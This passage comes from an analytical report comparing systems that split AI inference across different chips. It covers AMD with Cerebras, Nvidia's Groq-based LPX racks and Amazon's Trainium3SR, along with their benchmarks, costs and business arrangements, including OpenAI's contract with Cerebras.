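Customers who pay extra for speed often want very large models. OpenAI's Ultrafast preview sells access to one of its frontier models, and Chieng says one of the most common questions Cerebras hears is how to deploy large models. Her example, the 3-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well agents carry out tasks in a computer terminal, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%. A fivefold gain on a small model would be less useful to a customer choosing between those two.

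The objection is also weaker than it appears, because a system with Helios still needs a dozen wafers to hold the whole model and generate the answers. A large model therefore makes both systems expensive. It hurts the wafer-only system more, mainly because prompts and answers have to share the little memory the model leaves free.

### What has anyone measured?

Cerebras has run Kimi K2.6 on wafers alone. According to Digital Today, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured this setup at 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service, which used GPUs. With a 10,000-token prompt, it took 5.6 seconds to complete a 500-token answer.

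At 981 tokens per second, those 500 tokens take about half a second to generate. If the other five seconds were all spent reading the prompt (prefill), that step would account for about 91% of the time, roughly the share required for a fivefold gain. But Kimi K2.6 can reason at length before it answers, and about 5,000 reasoning tokens would also take five seconds to generate.

Reasoning is the more likely explanation, because Moonshot's own service took 163.7 seconds on the same test, far longer than it should need to read 10,000 tokens. Even without this problem, the test could not show how much of the wafers' power goes to prefill, because it times a single request and does not measure energy.

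Talpade's post of 17 November contains the first published result for the combined system. On 14 November, Cerebras moved prompt processing for GPT-OSS-120B from its CS-3 systems to AMD Instinct GPUs. Talpade reports five times the throughput per megawatt, with no loss in the speed at which users received tokens. A chart covering just over four hours compares the service before and after the switch.

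This is much better evidence than the July estimate because it comes from a live service and Cerebras included power in the comparison. It also partly answers TechRadar's objection, since a large gain evidently does not require a trillion-parameter model. At half a byte per parameter, GPT-OSS-120B takes up about 60 GB and would fit on two wafers.

But it does not confirm the July estimate. The model is different, and the unidentified Instinct GPUs may not have been in Helios racks. Talpade also leaves out the lengths of the prompts and answers, the cache hit rate and the power figures, and does not explain whether the megawatts are measured consumption or the machines' rated power.

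A live service's throughput also depends on how many requests customers send, and they are unlikely to have sent five times as many within minutes of the switch. Cerebras may have had a backlog of requests or reduced the number of machines behind the service. If the CS-3s had been underused before the switch, some of the improvement could have come from running fewer of them.

Nvidia announced its own pairing with Cerebras in December, promising "greater throughput per megawatt" but giving no figure. The pairing allows a useful comparison, because Cerebras can now use the same CS-3 systems for decode while either AMD or Nvidia GPUs handle the prompts.

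### A test that would settle it

An independent tester would need to run Kimi K2.6 on four systems: wafers alone, wafers with Helios, wafers with Nvidia's GB300 racks, and GPUs alone. Each would receive the same recorded requests and have the same opportunity to reuse old caches. The tester would compare tokens per watt at several speeds per user, report the wait for the first token, and check that the answers were correct.

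The power measurement should cover all the equipment, including idle GPUs and cooling. Leaving out cooling might understate the benefit of Helios, because Cerebras' wafers need unusually cold water and the combined system would use fewer wafers for the same output.

SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* offers a partial model for such a test. It states the prompt and answer lengths (8,000 and 1,000 tokens) and the number format. AMD's MI355X reached a peak of 2,687 tokens per second per GPU, about 67% of the result for a single server of Nvidia B200s. Against Nvidia's GB200 rack, the AMD chip was 4.7 to 5.3 times slower. The choice of baseline can therefore change a result as much as the improvement AMD and Cerebras claim.

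eWeek warns buyers not to treat the fivefold projection as a purchasing benchmark and recommends measuring the cost per completed request on their own traffic. At the estimates given earlier, the parts for twelve CS-3s cost about $5.4 million, roughly the price of one Helios rack. A small operator that bought both the rack and the CS-3s could double its hardware bill to save electricity, and would benefit financially only if it had enough customers to use the extra capacity.

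Neither the July estimate nor the November measurement includes a GPU-only result, which would probably matter most to those buyers. GPUs alone might well be the most efficient option at 50 tokens per second per user, but they may not be able to run a model this large at 750.

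## How does the deal compare with Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with Groq?

Nvidia and AMD have similar plans, in which GPUs process the prompt and SRAM-based chips help generate the answer. Nvidia spent billions of dollars on a licence and a team of engineers to get its SRAM chips, while AMD partnered with Cerebras, which already had them. Cerebras' wafers generate the whole answer alone, whereas Nvidia's main design also uses GPUs to generate every token.

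### What Nvidia bought

In December 2025 Groq, which makes the GroqRack used in the experiments described earlier, gave Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), keeps a model in SRAM, as Cerebras' wafer does. According to Groq's announcement, its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia, while Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep running its cloud service.

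Groq did not disclose a price. The $20 billion figure comes from press reports, including one by CNBC, cited in The American Bazaar, that Nvidia had agreed to acquire the company outright. Nvidia's annual filing gives a lower figure, which The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) summarizes as $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year. The $3 billion difference may be pay that depends on staff staying at Nvidia, since companies normally count such pay as an operating expense and not as part of a purchase price.

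Nvidia valued Groq's technology at only $2.5 billion. It recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to specific assets. Accountants include the value of an experienced team in goodwill, so most of the money seems to have gone on Groq's people and on what Nvidia hopes to do with them. American accounting rules allow goodwill only when a company buys a business, so Nvidia accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business even though the contract is a licence.

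Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, say Nvidia might have wanted this structure because competition authorities would probably have blocked a full acquisition, given Nvidia's market share. A licence reduces or removes the need for their approval and takes effect at once. Nvidia had a product design less than four months after the deal.

Groq kept its company, its cloud service, its trademarks and the right to license the technology to others. The licensing right is worth less now that most of the engineers have left. In October, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reported that former employees were suing Groq's board, alleging that the deal handed Nvidia both the LPU and the team that built it, and that the board kept billions from other shareholders. Groq now plans to deploy Nvidia's racks, which would make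 it a customer for technology it invented.

### The Groq 3 LPX rack

NVIDIA (2026) announced the first product, the Groq 3 LPX, on 16 March. It is a rack of 256 Groq chips that works beside Nvidia's counterpart to Helios, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 Rubin GPUs. Each Groq chip has 500 MB of SRAM and reads it at 150 terabytes per second. NVIDIA's technical introduction lists rack totals of 128 GB of SRAM, 40 petabytes per second of bandwidth and 315 petaflops of arithmetic. The rack has about as much SRAM as three Cerebras CS-3 systems, with roughly 60% of their bandwidth and nearly seven times their arithmetic.

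Cerebras avoids many connections between chips by making one enormous chip, while Groq uses small chips and schedules the data moving between them in advance. Groq's compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the hardware, sets the clock cycles on which each piece of data will leave one chip and arrive at another. In an ordinary network, two messages may need the same link at once, and the hardware has to resolve the conflict as it happens, which causes delays. When a model exchanges many small messages for every token, these delays can take longer than the arithmetic.

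Nvidia claims that Rubin racks with LPX deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its GB200 rack. That figure is for a model with 2 trillion parameters and a context of 400,000 tokens, running at 400 tokens per second per user. The GB200 is an older GPU system, so part of the gain comes from the newer Rubin GPUs. As a rough guide to how much, Nvidia expects Rubin racks alone to bring in up to five times the GB200's revenue per megawatt, and up to ten times with LPX, so adding the Groq chips only doubles the revenue estimate.

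The choice of speed also matters, because a comparison near a GPU's limit can produce almost any ratio. Lockwood (2026) complained in *GTC 2026 recap* that the numerical case for Nvidia's new hardware rested on "convoluted plots" that concealed how complex and fragile the systems were becoming. Lockwood disclaims expertise in AI, but the criticism seems fair for this claim by Nvidia. The claim also can't be compared with AMD and Cerebras' fivefold figure, because Nvidia's baseline is a GPU rack and theirs is a group of wafers.

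The one outside measurement comes from Artificial Analysis, which tested an LPX system in Nvidia's own data centre with Gemma 4 31B, an open model, and a 100,000-token prompt. The median speed was 3,431 tokens per second, according to Nvidia, and almost the same with a 10,000-token prompt. This is very fast, but a 31-billion-parameter model fits easily in one rack's SRAM, so the test doesn't show how the system would perform on the trillion-parameter models that Nvidia built it for.

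In March, Nvidia said the chip was in full production, and on 24 August NVIDIA (2026) announced the same for the LPX product. The cloud company Nebius was the first to adopt it, but its service was still only planned in August, as was Groq's in October. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* cites supply-chain reports of 1.5 million chips in 2026, enough to fill almost 5,900 racks, but those reports don't show how many racks are serving customers. On 1 December, Nvidia presented the product again at an event in Washington, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Introduces Groq 3 LPX, Highlights OpenShell for AI-Agent Security* (2026).

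### Splitting every layer

Each layer of a language model has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward part. Attention relates the newest token to all the earlier ones, so it has to read the user's KV cache. The feed-forward part then passes the result through fixed networks, which are the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. This step needs only the current token and the model's weights.

Batching helps the feed-forward part, where users share the weights, far more than attention, where each user has a separate cache. Nvidia therefore runs the two parts on different machines, a method called attention–FFN disaggregation that two earlier systems, MegaScale-Infer and Step-3, introduced. For each new token:

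1. The Rubin GPUs, which have already read the prompt and kept its KV cache, run attention for one layer.
2. They send the result to the Groq chips that hold the chosen experts. This is a short list of numbers, known as activations.
3. The Groq chips run the experts and send the output back.
4. The GPUs start on the next layer, and the exchange repeats until the last layer produces a token.

In the service AMD and Cerebras announced, the GPUs send the whole cache to the wafers once per turn and do nothing more until the next prompt.

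The table gives estimates for each approach when Kimi K2.6 processes a 140,000-token prompt and generates a 396-token answer. The model has 61 layers, and each activation vector has 7,168 numbers, or about 7 KB at one byte per number. The estimates assume one message in each direction per layer. Sending separate copies to experts on different chips would increase the traffic.

| | Wafers do all of decode | GPUs keep attention |
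|---|---|---|
| Crossings between machines | 1 per answer | 122 per token, about 48,000 per answer |
| Data sent per answer | 4.9 GB, or 39 MB if the wafers kept the old cache | about 350 MB |
| Cache location during decode | SRAM | HBM |
| Conversations of this length that fit | 5 on twelve wafers | about 4,000 in one Rubin rack |

### What each split costs

Nvidia's split needs a link with very low latency, but not especially high bandwidth. For a short answer to a long prompt, it can move far less data than sending the whole cache would.

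Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, gave a target of about 1,000 tokens per second, or one millisecond per token, in a press session that Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026) transcribed. If Kimi K2.6 needs 122 crossings per token, each can take at most 8 microseconds, even if the arithmetic takes no time. A request on twelve CS-3s makes only about a dozen hops between wafers per token, at roughly 5 microseconds each.

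The first LPX racks lack NVLink, the fast link that joins Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues report that a separate chip in each tray instead translates Groq's signals into Ethernet, which carries them to the GPUs. They warn that this traffic can become the bottleneck when the delay has to be very short. Nvidia claims on its product page that the connections "reduce latency to near zero" but doesn't give a figure.

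Software can work around some of the delay by dividing users into two groups, so that the Groq chips work on one while the GPUs work on the other. This keeps both kinds of chip busy but doesn't shorten any one user's wait. Newer models may help more. In NVIDIA's August description, data crosses between the chips only at layers with full attention. Kimi K3 has 24 such layers out of 93, which would cut the crossings to about 48 per token.

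In return, Nvidia's split largely solves the memory problem that Cerebras has. The cache for one 140,000-token conversation takes up 4.9 GB, which would fill about ten Groq chips but is a tiny part of the 20.7 TB of HBM in a Rubin rack. Buck acknowledged that LPX could run a whole model alone, but said it would take dozens of racks. With the GPUs holding the caches, he said it would take two LPX racks and one Rubin rack.

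That figure looks optimistic for the largest models. Two LPX racks have 256 GB of SRAM, only about half of what Kimi K2.6's weights need at 4 bits each. An operator would have to use four racks or keep some experts in slower memory. Buck did mention ratios of up to four to one.

Keeping the cache in HBM also makes long conversations slower. One Rubin GPU would need about 0.2 milliseconds per token to read the 4.9 GB cache, a fifth of the time available at 1,000 tokens per second. For a 400,000-token conversation, it would need more than 0.6 milliseconds. Several GPUs could share the reading, but they would then have to exchange results. A wafer can read the cache in almost no time, if it fits.

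The wafer design also makes it easier to use GPUs from different companies. Any machine that can produce a correct KV cache can do prefill, and the link has to carry the cache only once per turn. This is partly why Cerebras has been able to pair its wafers with chips from three different companies. Under Nvidia's split, the GPUs and Groq chips have to stay synchronized throughout the answer, and a delay in either delays the next token.

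NVIDIA also lists two other ways to divide the work between GPUs and LPX. In one, the GPUs send the cache to LPX once per turn and LPX does all of decode, as in the AMD and Cerebras design. In the other, LPX runs a small draft model that predicts several tokens ahead, and the GPUs check those tokens in one pass with the full model. Only the draft tokens cross between the racks, so the link hardly affects performance. Patel and colleagues estimate that this method typically yields 1.5 to 2 tokens per step. ServeTheHome considers it well suited to LPX because a draft model is small enough to fit in LPX's SRAM.

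An Nvidia customer can therefore change how the work is divided to suit the model, whereas AMD and Cerebras have announced only one arrangement. Nvidia's main arrangement splits attention from the experts, which Shan and colleagues judge worthwhile only with rack-scale links. AMD's GPUs lacked those links before Helios, so AMD and Cerebras could hardly have copied that arrangement earlier.

### Rubin CPX, the prefill chip

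Nvidia had previously planned specialized hardware for the opposite stage of inference. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a GPU it described as "purpose-built" for long-context work. Rubin CPX would process long prompts while ordinary Rubin GPUs generated the answers. Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* lists 30 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic and 128 GB of GDDR7 instead of the more expensive HBM, with a release planned for the end of 2026.

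By March 2026 Nvidia had dropped Rubin CPX from that year's plans. Buck told reporters that Nvidia had "pulled CPX" to concentrate on decode with the Groq chips. According to the Korean publication The Elec, as cited by PC Gamer, the industry saw the project as "effectively cancelled". Buck said CPX was still a good idea, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* reports that it may return with Feynman, a GPU generation due in 2028.

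Buck reasoned that a prefill chip shortens only the wait for the first token, and an operator can do that by adding ordinary GPUs, because prefill divides easily among them. Decode is much harder to speed up this way.

Splitting attention from the experts probably also made CPX less attractive. In that design, the GPUs have to read KV caches quickly throughout decode, which a chip without HBM would do poorly, so an operator using CPX would have needed three kinds of machine instead of two. Cerebras avoids this problem because its wafers read the caches during decode. A cheap prefill chip like CPX might suit Cerebras better than Helios does, but for now neither Nvidia nor AMD sells one.

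### Owning the chip or working with a partner

Shan and colleagues call AMD's partnership a strategy "somewhat similar to the Nvidia-Groq deal". The aims are similar, since AMD and Nvidia both wanted SRAM to extend their GPU systems to speeds that GPUs reach only at great expense, but the business arrangements have much less in common.

Nvidia could easily afford its deal. It reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter in which it signed, so $17 billion was about three weeks' sales. The same sum would be two quarters of AMD's data-centre revenue at its record rate. Buying Cerebras would have cost AMD far more. TechRadar puts Cerebras's share price at around $227 in late June 2026, which implies a market value of nearly $50 billion. AMD and Cerebras disclosed no payment in either direction.

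Ownership gives Nvidia control over future chips, whereas AMD can only ask Cerebras for changes. That control has had little effect on the present chip, Groq 3. Patel and colleagues say that Nvidia had no part in designing it, and Buck described only a few last-minute changes. The next version, LP35, will add Nvidia's 4-bit number format. The bigger change comes with LP40, which will have NVLink and which Nvidia is designing together with its Feynman GPUs. If those plans hold, each crossing between GPU and LPU should get faster, which matters a great deal when each token requires more than a hundred crossings.

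Software is another reason to own both systems rather than work with a partner. Groq's programmers have joined the team behind Dynamo, Nvidia's system for directing requests, so one group can work on both sides of the connection. AMD and Cerebras have separate software and priorities, which is tolerable when their machines exchange one cache per turn but would be a serious handicap if they had to exchange data at every layer.

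Nvidia also earns the profit on both racks. Patel and colleagues note that Samsung makes the Groq chip, which uses no HBM or advanced packaging, so Nvidia can sell LPX without making fewer GPUs. AMD profits only from its own hardware, while Cerebras keeps the profit on its wafers and, on Cerebras Cloud, the customer relationship. A buyer of the combined AMD and Cerebras system may also pay two companies' margins, although buying both racks from Nvidia does not guarantee low prices.

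The best argument for AMD's approach is that it risks little. Buck himself said that LPX would not add value for most of the inference market, including ordinary chatbots and offline work, which Rubin racks can handle alone. If the demand for very fast answers proves small, Nvidia will have paid $17 billion for a niche product and AMD will have lost some engineering time. Partnering was also quick. Cerebras moved a live service onto AMD's GPUs in November, less than four months after the announcement, whereas Nvidia took eight months to reach full production. (Cerebras had a head start, since its wafers were already running in data centres.)

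AMD is vulnerable because it supplies the half of the system that is easier to replace. Cerebras can buy prefill hardware from Amazon or, since December, from Nvidia, and will presumably favour whichever supplier's hardware processes prompts at the lowest cost. AMD would have more trouble finding another supplier of wafer-scale chips or an equivalent. Groq's licence to Nvidia is non-exclusive, so AMD could in theory ask for one too, but it would get the designs without most of the people who understand them.

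Owning Groq's technology didn't stop Nvidia from working with Cerebras either. Earlier in 2026, Nvidia had criticized designs with "large concentrations of on-die compute and memory", arguing that they postpone the networking problem until a model outgrows one chip. It named no company, but Cerebras fits the description best. By December, Nvidia was evidently willing to sell GPUs for use with those designs, so it also gets a share of the business if customers prefer wafers to LPX.

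### Was AMD responding to Nvidia?

The timing is consistent with AMD responding to Nvidia. Nvidia signed with Groq in December 2025 and unveiled LPX in March 2026, and AMD announced its partnership with Cerebras in July. AMD was launching Helios as a rival to Nvidia's Rubin racks, and without Cerebras it would have had nothing comparable to LPX to show customers.

Cerebras, though, had its own reasons for the partnership. Its wafers are inefficient at reading long prompts, and it had already announced a similar arrangement with Amazon in March 2026. The idea of using different chips for the two stages was also older than the Groq deal, as Nvidia's own CPX shows. Cerebras would probably have made an agreement like this with some GPU maker anyway. Nvidia's move better explains why AMD wanted to be that GPU maker and to have an announcement ready for the Helios launch.

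## Which other systems split inference between two kinds of chip?

Amazon announced a similar service, using the same Cerebras hardware, four months before AMD did, but AMD's reached customers first. Two more mixed systems followed on 1 December 2026. One combines Nvidia's GPUs with Cerebras' wafers. The other combines two of Amazon's own chips and could replace Cerebras in Amazon's data centres. Ordinary AI chips have also become faster, which weakens the case for adding a second kind.

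### The Amazon collaboration

On 13 March 2026, Cerebras and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced a service in which Amazon's Trainium chips would process prompts and Cerebras's CS-3 systems would generate the answers. AWS planned to install both in its data centres and sell the service through Amazon Bedrock, where customers pay to use AI models from Amazon and other companies (Amazon, 2026). Converge Digest's *Cerebras Posts Q1 Revenue, Expands OpenAI and AWS Partnerships* (2026) identifies the Amazon chip as Trainium3, the current generation.

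The KV cache would travel over the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), Amazon's own network device. According to SiliconANGLE, EFA speeds up transfers by bypassing each server's operating system and manages congestion automatically. Amazon promised that the CS-3s would work with Nitro, the system that handles security and networking for its cloud servers and keeps customers' data separate.

In March, Amazon expected to launch "in the next couple of months", or around May. In June, Cerebras told investors that it expected the partnership to affect its business mainly in 2027, according to Converge Digest. In its August results, Cerebras said it expected the launch in the first quarter of 2027, at least seven months later than the March announcement implied. In mid-November, Talpade listed Amazon as an early-access partner, along with Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute.

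In its August results, Cerebras gave no reason for the delay, and neither did its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, in the prepared remarks translated in Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. Cerebras had said in June that a shortage of data-centre space was the main limit on its growth, but that is a poor explanation for this delay, because Amazon was going to house the machines itself.

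A shortage of working CS-3s is more plausible. Cerebras was renting systems back from an existing customer at the time, and it had promised OpenAI a lot of capacity. The integration may also have been harder than expected. Amazon had to fit another company's unusual machine into its own network and security system, whereas Cerebras could install AMD's GPUs in its own data centres.

### How the Amazon and AMD versions differ

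| | Amazon and Cerebras | AMD and Cerebras |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 13 March 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Prefill | Trainium3 | Instinct GPUs (Helios racks in the July plan) |
| Decode | CS-3 | CS-3 |
| Network | EFA | Undisclosed in July; RDMA by November |
| Location | Amazon's data centres | Cerebras' data centres |
| Seller | Amazon, through Bedrock | Cerebras, at first through Cerebras Cloud |
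| Exclusivity | Bedrock only | None announced |
| Claimed gain | 5x the fast-token capacity in the same hardware footprint | Up to 5x the tokens per second per watt |
| Original launch date | "Next couple of months" | Second half of 2026 |
| Status | Early access in November; launch expected in early 2027 | Live for one model since 14 November |

On Cerebras Cloud, Cerebras runs the machines and deals with the customers, and AMD is a supplier. But on Bedrock, Amazon does both, and Cerebras is the supplier.

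The companies did not disclose whether Amazon would buy the CS-3s, rent them or share the revenue. Feldman told investors in August that Cerebras' backlog of contracted work, about $25 billion, included nothing from Amazon. So Amazon had probably not placed a large binding order by then, although it might be planning to pay by usage. Feldman expected the first revenue from large cloud companies in mid-2027.

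Amazon's exclusivity apparently did not stop Cerebras from selling split services elsewhere, including one with AMD. The March release says Cerebras' disaggregated inference is "available exclusively through Amazon Bedrock", but it also calls AWS the "first cloud provider" for it, which implies that others could follow. In June, Cerebras told investors to expect systems with several hardware partners from the second half of the year.

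The narrower reading fits Cerebras's later partnership with AMD. Customers who want Trainium and CS-3 together have to use Bedrock, but Cerebras was free to pair the same wafers with AMD's GPUs and sell that service itself. The contract is not public, so it could also have contained a broader restriction that expired before July.

The two fivefold claims are also easy to confuse. In March, Cerebras promised five times as much "high-speed token capacity" in the same hardware footprint, meaning the same amount of equipment could serve more users at Cerebras' existing speed. SiliconANGLE reported this as a fivefold increase in output speed, which is a different claim. The AMD figure is for power rather than footprint, and a system could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

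David Brown, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, promised inference "an order of magnitude faster" than anything available, but did not name a baseline. Cerebras' own cloud already offered CS-3s, so he almost certainly did not mean ten times faster than those.

Amazon also wrote in its release that decode typically takes up most of inference time, which seems to conflict with the fivefold gain. A fivefold gain from removing prefill alone requires prefill to take 80% of a wafer's time. Amazon may have been describing ordinary chips, on which decode is much slower than on a wafer and so takes a larger share of the time.

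### Amazon's own decode chip

On 1 December 2026, Amazon unveiled Trainium3SR, a rival to its partner Cerebras's product. It pairs Trainium3 with a new SRAM-based chip of Amazon's own design. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Trainium3 handles prefill and the new chip handles decode, the same split as in the Cerebras version. Amazon offered Trainium3SR immediately in limited preview and planned to add capacity over the next few months.

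Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, an open-weight model it released the same day. Ergo runs at 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and at up to 2,200 with the SRAM chip. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026).

That makes Ergo about as large as Kimi K2.6, which Artificial Analysis measured at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras' wafers. Amazon's figure is more than twice as high, for a model with 1.7 times as many active parameters. The comparison is loose because Amazon quoted a peak speed for its own system, while Artificial Analysis measured a service from outside. Even so, Amazon may no longer need Cerebras to offer very fast inference.

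Cost could still favour Cerebras. Ergo's weights take up about 550 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A Groq chip holds about half a gigabyte of SRAM, as does each of the 84 rectangles on a Cerebras wafer. If Amazon's chip holds a similar amount, one copy of Ergo would need about 1,100 chips. Amazon could use fewer by keeping part of the model in Trainium3's HBM, as Nvidia does with attention in its main Groq design, but the two kinds of chip would then have to exchange data the whole time they were generating an answer.

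Amazon did not cancel the Cerebras service when it announced Trainium3SR, and it could sell both. It may have delayed the Cerebras launch partly because its own chip was nearly ready, although there is no direct evidence of this. Xie and colleagues had told their paying subscribers about Trainium3SR in early October, so the project was well advanced by then.

Cerebras now has three large prefill partners, and two of them, Amazon and Nvidia, also have SRAM chips for decode. AMD has not announced such a chip, so it depends on Cerebras more than the other two do and is less of a threat to Cerebras.

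### Wafers with other companies' chips

Cerebras has designed its software to work with many prefill chips. According to Talpade, companies that want to run a split system in their own data centres can take the complete software package, which is quicker to set up, or use a smaller kit that connects their existing prefill software to Cerebras' decode engine. The smaller kit includes a simulated decode machine, so programmers can start work before they have a CS-3.

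This opens a larger market than Cerebras Cloud alone. Feldman argued in August that splitting the work could benefit owners of any GPU, and suggested that companies with large fleets connect some of their GPUs to Cerebras systems. A company that already owns suitable GPUs would not have to buy Helios racks for prefill, but it would still have to buy enough wafers to hold the model.

The December agreement with Nvidia applies this idea to the most widely used AI GPUs. Nvidia expected the service to reach Cerebras Cloud before the end of 2026, and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks are due to join in 2027. Operators can move GPUs between prompt processing and other work as demand changes, so the GPUs don't have to sit idle. Operators could in principle do the same with Helios racks.

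Nvidia and Cerebras are also exploring NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's fast internal links. Sending one KV cache per turn does not obviously need such a link. The link would be more useful if the GPUs later helped with every token, as in Nvidia's Groq system, but the companies have not announced such a plan.

### The case for one kind of chip

Amazon does not expect every customer to want a split system. Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Amazon's chip-design division, Annapurna Labs, said AWS would continue to offer cheaper Trainium-only services alongside the Cerebras combination, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*. "Our job is to push the speed and lower the price," he said.

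Chips that handle both stages can be very cheap to run. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPU, both in-house AI chips, match or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens in SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. It attributes Amazon's result partly to a low-cost supply chain and partly to a chip designed for AI from the start. A customer who wants the cheapest tokens has little reason to add SRAM chips to such a system.

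At 400 tokens per second, Trainium3 alone would generate the programmer's 1,500-token edit in a little under 4 seconds, compared with 30 seconds at 50 tokens per second. Adding the SRAM chip would raise the speed to 2,200 tokens per second and cut the time to about 0.7 seconds. Over a task with 40 such edits, total decode time would fall from 20 minutes to two and a half minutes on Trainium3 alone, and to 27 seconds with the SRAM chip. Most of the time saved comes from the increase from 50 to 400 tokens per second, which needs only Trainium3. At that speed, running tests and processing prompts may well take longer than writing the edits.

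But Amazon may need small batches to reach 400 tokens per second, and small batches make each token expensive. Dotson's article does not give the batch size or the cost at that speed. A system with SRAM might serve more users at 400 tokens per second for the same money, which would make it worth having even for customers who never need 2,200 tokens per second. The fairest comparison would be cost per token at the same speed.

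An operator using one kind of chip can also switch any machine between prefill and decode as demand changes, keep one set of spare parts, and avoid converting KV caches between two manufacturers' formats. Feldman acknowledged that splitting particularly suits workloads with known traffic patterns.

Large cloud companies can handle unpredictable traffic better. Cerebras' management told investors in June that these companies can examine the shape of each request and send it to whichever system suits it. Amazon has a large and varied stream of requests, and it has other work for any Trainium chips not needed for prefill.

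## Who stands to gain, and how was the deal received?

Cerebras probably gains more than AMD from the partnership. It has too few wafers to meet demand, and Helios would let each one spend more of its time generating answers. AMD gets a Helios customer and a fast service to compete with Nvidia's, though perhaps not much revenue. OpenAI buys from both companies and could benefit too, but neither said OpenAI would use the joint service.

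### What Cerebras gets

How much Cerebras earns from a more efficient system depends on how its customers pay. According to the prospectus for its May share sale, Cerebras lets customers buy inference by the token or reserve dedicated capacity for long periods. If a wafer produces five times as many tokens, Cerebras could earn up to five times the revenue from it by selling them individually, if there is enough demand. A customer who has reserved the wafer gets the extra tokens at no extra charge, unless Cerebras raises the price of the capacity.

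The extra income would help Cerebras. In its June results, Cerebras (2026) forecast that its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, would fall from 47% in the first quarter to between 36% and 38% in the second. It also expected an adjusted operating loss of about 30% of revenue for the full year.

Helios should also shorten the wait for an answer to a long prompt, but each conversation would still use as much of the wafers' scarce SRAM as before.

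The partnership may also bring Cerebras new customers. The company depends on a handful of large buyers, and AMD already sells to many of the cloud companies and AI labs Cerebras wants to reach. In the joint release, Cerebras chief executive Andrew Feldman welcomed the chance to reach "even more customers". Julie Choi, the company's marketing chief, told SiliconANGLE that demand was strongest for coding agents, real-time voice and multimodal generation (text, images and sound).

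### What AMD gets

AMD can now offer very fast inference without an SRAM chip of its own. Digital Citizen's *AMD Partners With Cerebras to Boost Helios AI Inference Efficiency* describes this as the deal's main benefit for AMD, which can keep Helios as its main product and leave the specialized part to Cerebras.

The deal also protects AMD against a change in what customers buy. "I think we're going to see more workload disaggregation," Lisa Su told reporters, according to Axios (2026). If she is right, some of the money customers would have spent on GPUs will go to companies like Cerebras instead, but AMD will get part of it back by supplying the prefill half.

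That part may be modest. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras covers 750 megawatts, enough for about 30,000 CS-3s at 25 kilowatts each, ignoring cooling and other equipment. Suppose they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6, with 64 users for every 19 wafers, and handled requests like the earlier coding example, with a 25,000-token file and a 1,500-token edit. About 170 Helios racks, running at a third of peak speed, could then read all the prompts. At the price estimated in the press, the racks would cost a little under $1 billion.

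Shorter answers would require more racks, because the wafers would finish each one sooner and need new prompts more often. With 400-token answers, the same calculation gives about 650 racks and a cost of around $3.4 billion, spread over several years. The total cost is less than half of the data-centre division's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

AMD's gain is therefore likely to be mostly strategic. Helios is new, and every customer AMD can name makes it easier to persuade the next one. TechRadar suggests that investors might see the partnership as another endorsement of AMD's direction. It is a small endorsement compared with Anthropic's.

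### OpenAI's contract with Cerebras

OpenAI and Cerebras announced their contract on 14 January 2026. Cerebras would provide 750 megawatts of computing power in stages through 2028 and host the machines itself. The companies didn't disclose the terms, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who put the value at more than $10 billion.

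Cerebras gave a much higher figure in April, when it filed to list its shares. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the contract was worth more than $20 billion and gave OpenAI an option on another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030. The basic order was still 750 megawatts, so a larger basic order does not explain the difference. Bloomberg's sources may have left out part of the contract, or the companies may have changed the terms. The later figure is more reliable because Cerebras is legally responsible for what it tells investors, but some coverage of the AMD partnership in July still used the old one.

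Even the lower figure would have been very large for Cerebras, whose 2025 revenue was $510 million. Under the contract, OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* explains that Cerebras owes no interest if it repays the loan by delivering computing capacity. Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants, or rights to buy, for up to 33.4 million shares, which would be about 13% of the company after the new shares were issued. The companies also agreed to design future OpenAI models and Cerebras hardware together.

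OpenAI has released two products through this relationship so far. Codex-Spark, a model for interactive coding, generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, generates up to 750 tokens per second, but OpenAI launched that service only as a limited preview.

### Could OpenAI use the joint service?

OpenAI is also a large AMD customer and is due to receive its own Helios racks. AMD says the two companies are using Triton, OpenAI's framework for programming GPUs, to optimize GPT-class models for the MI455X. Shan and colleagues believe OpenAI will also be the main user of the Helios racks that Microsoft plans to install in its Azure cloud.

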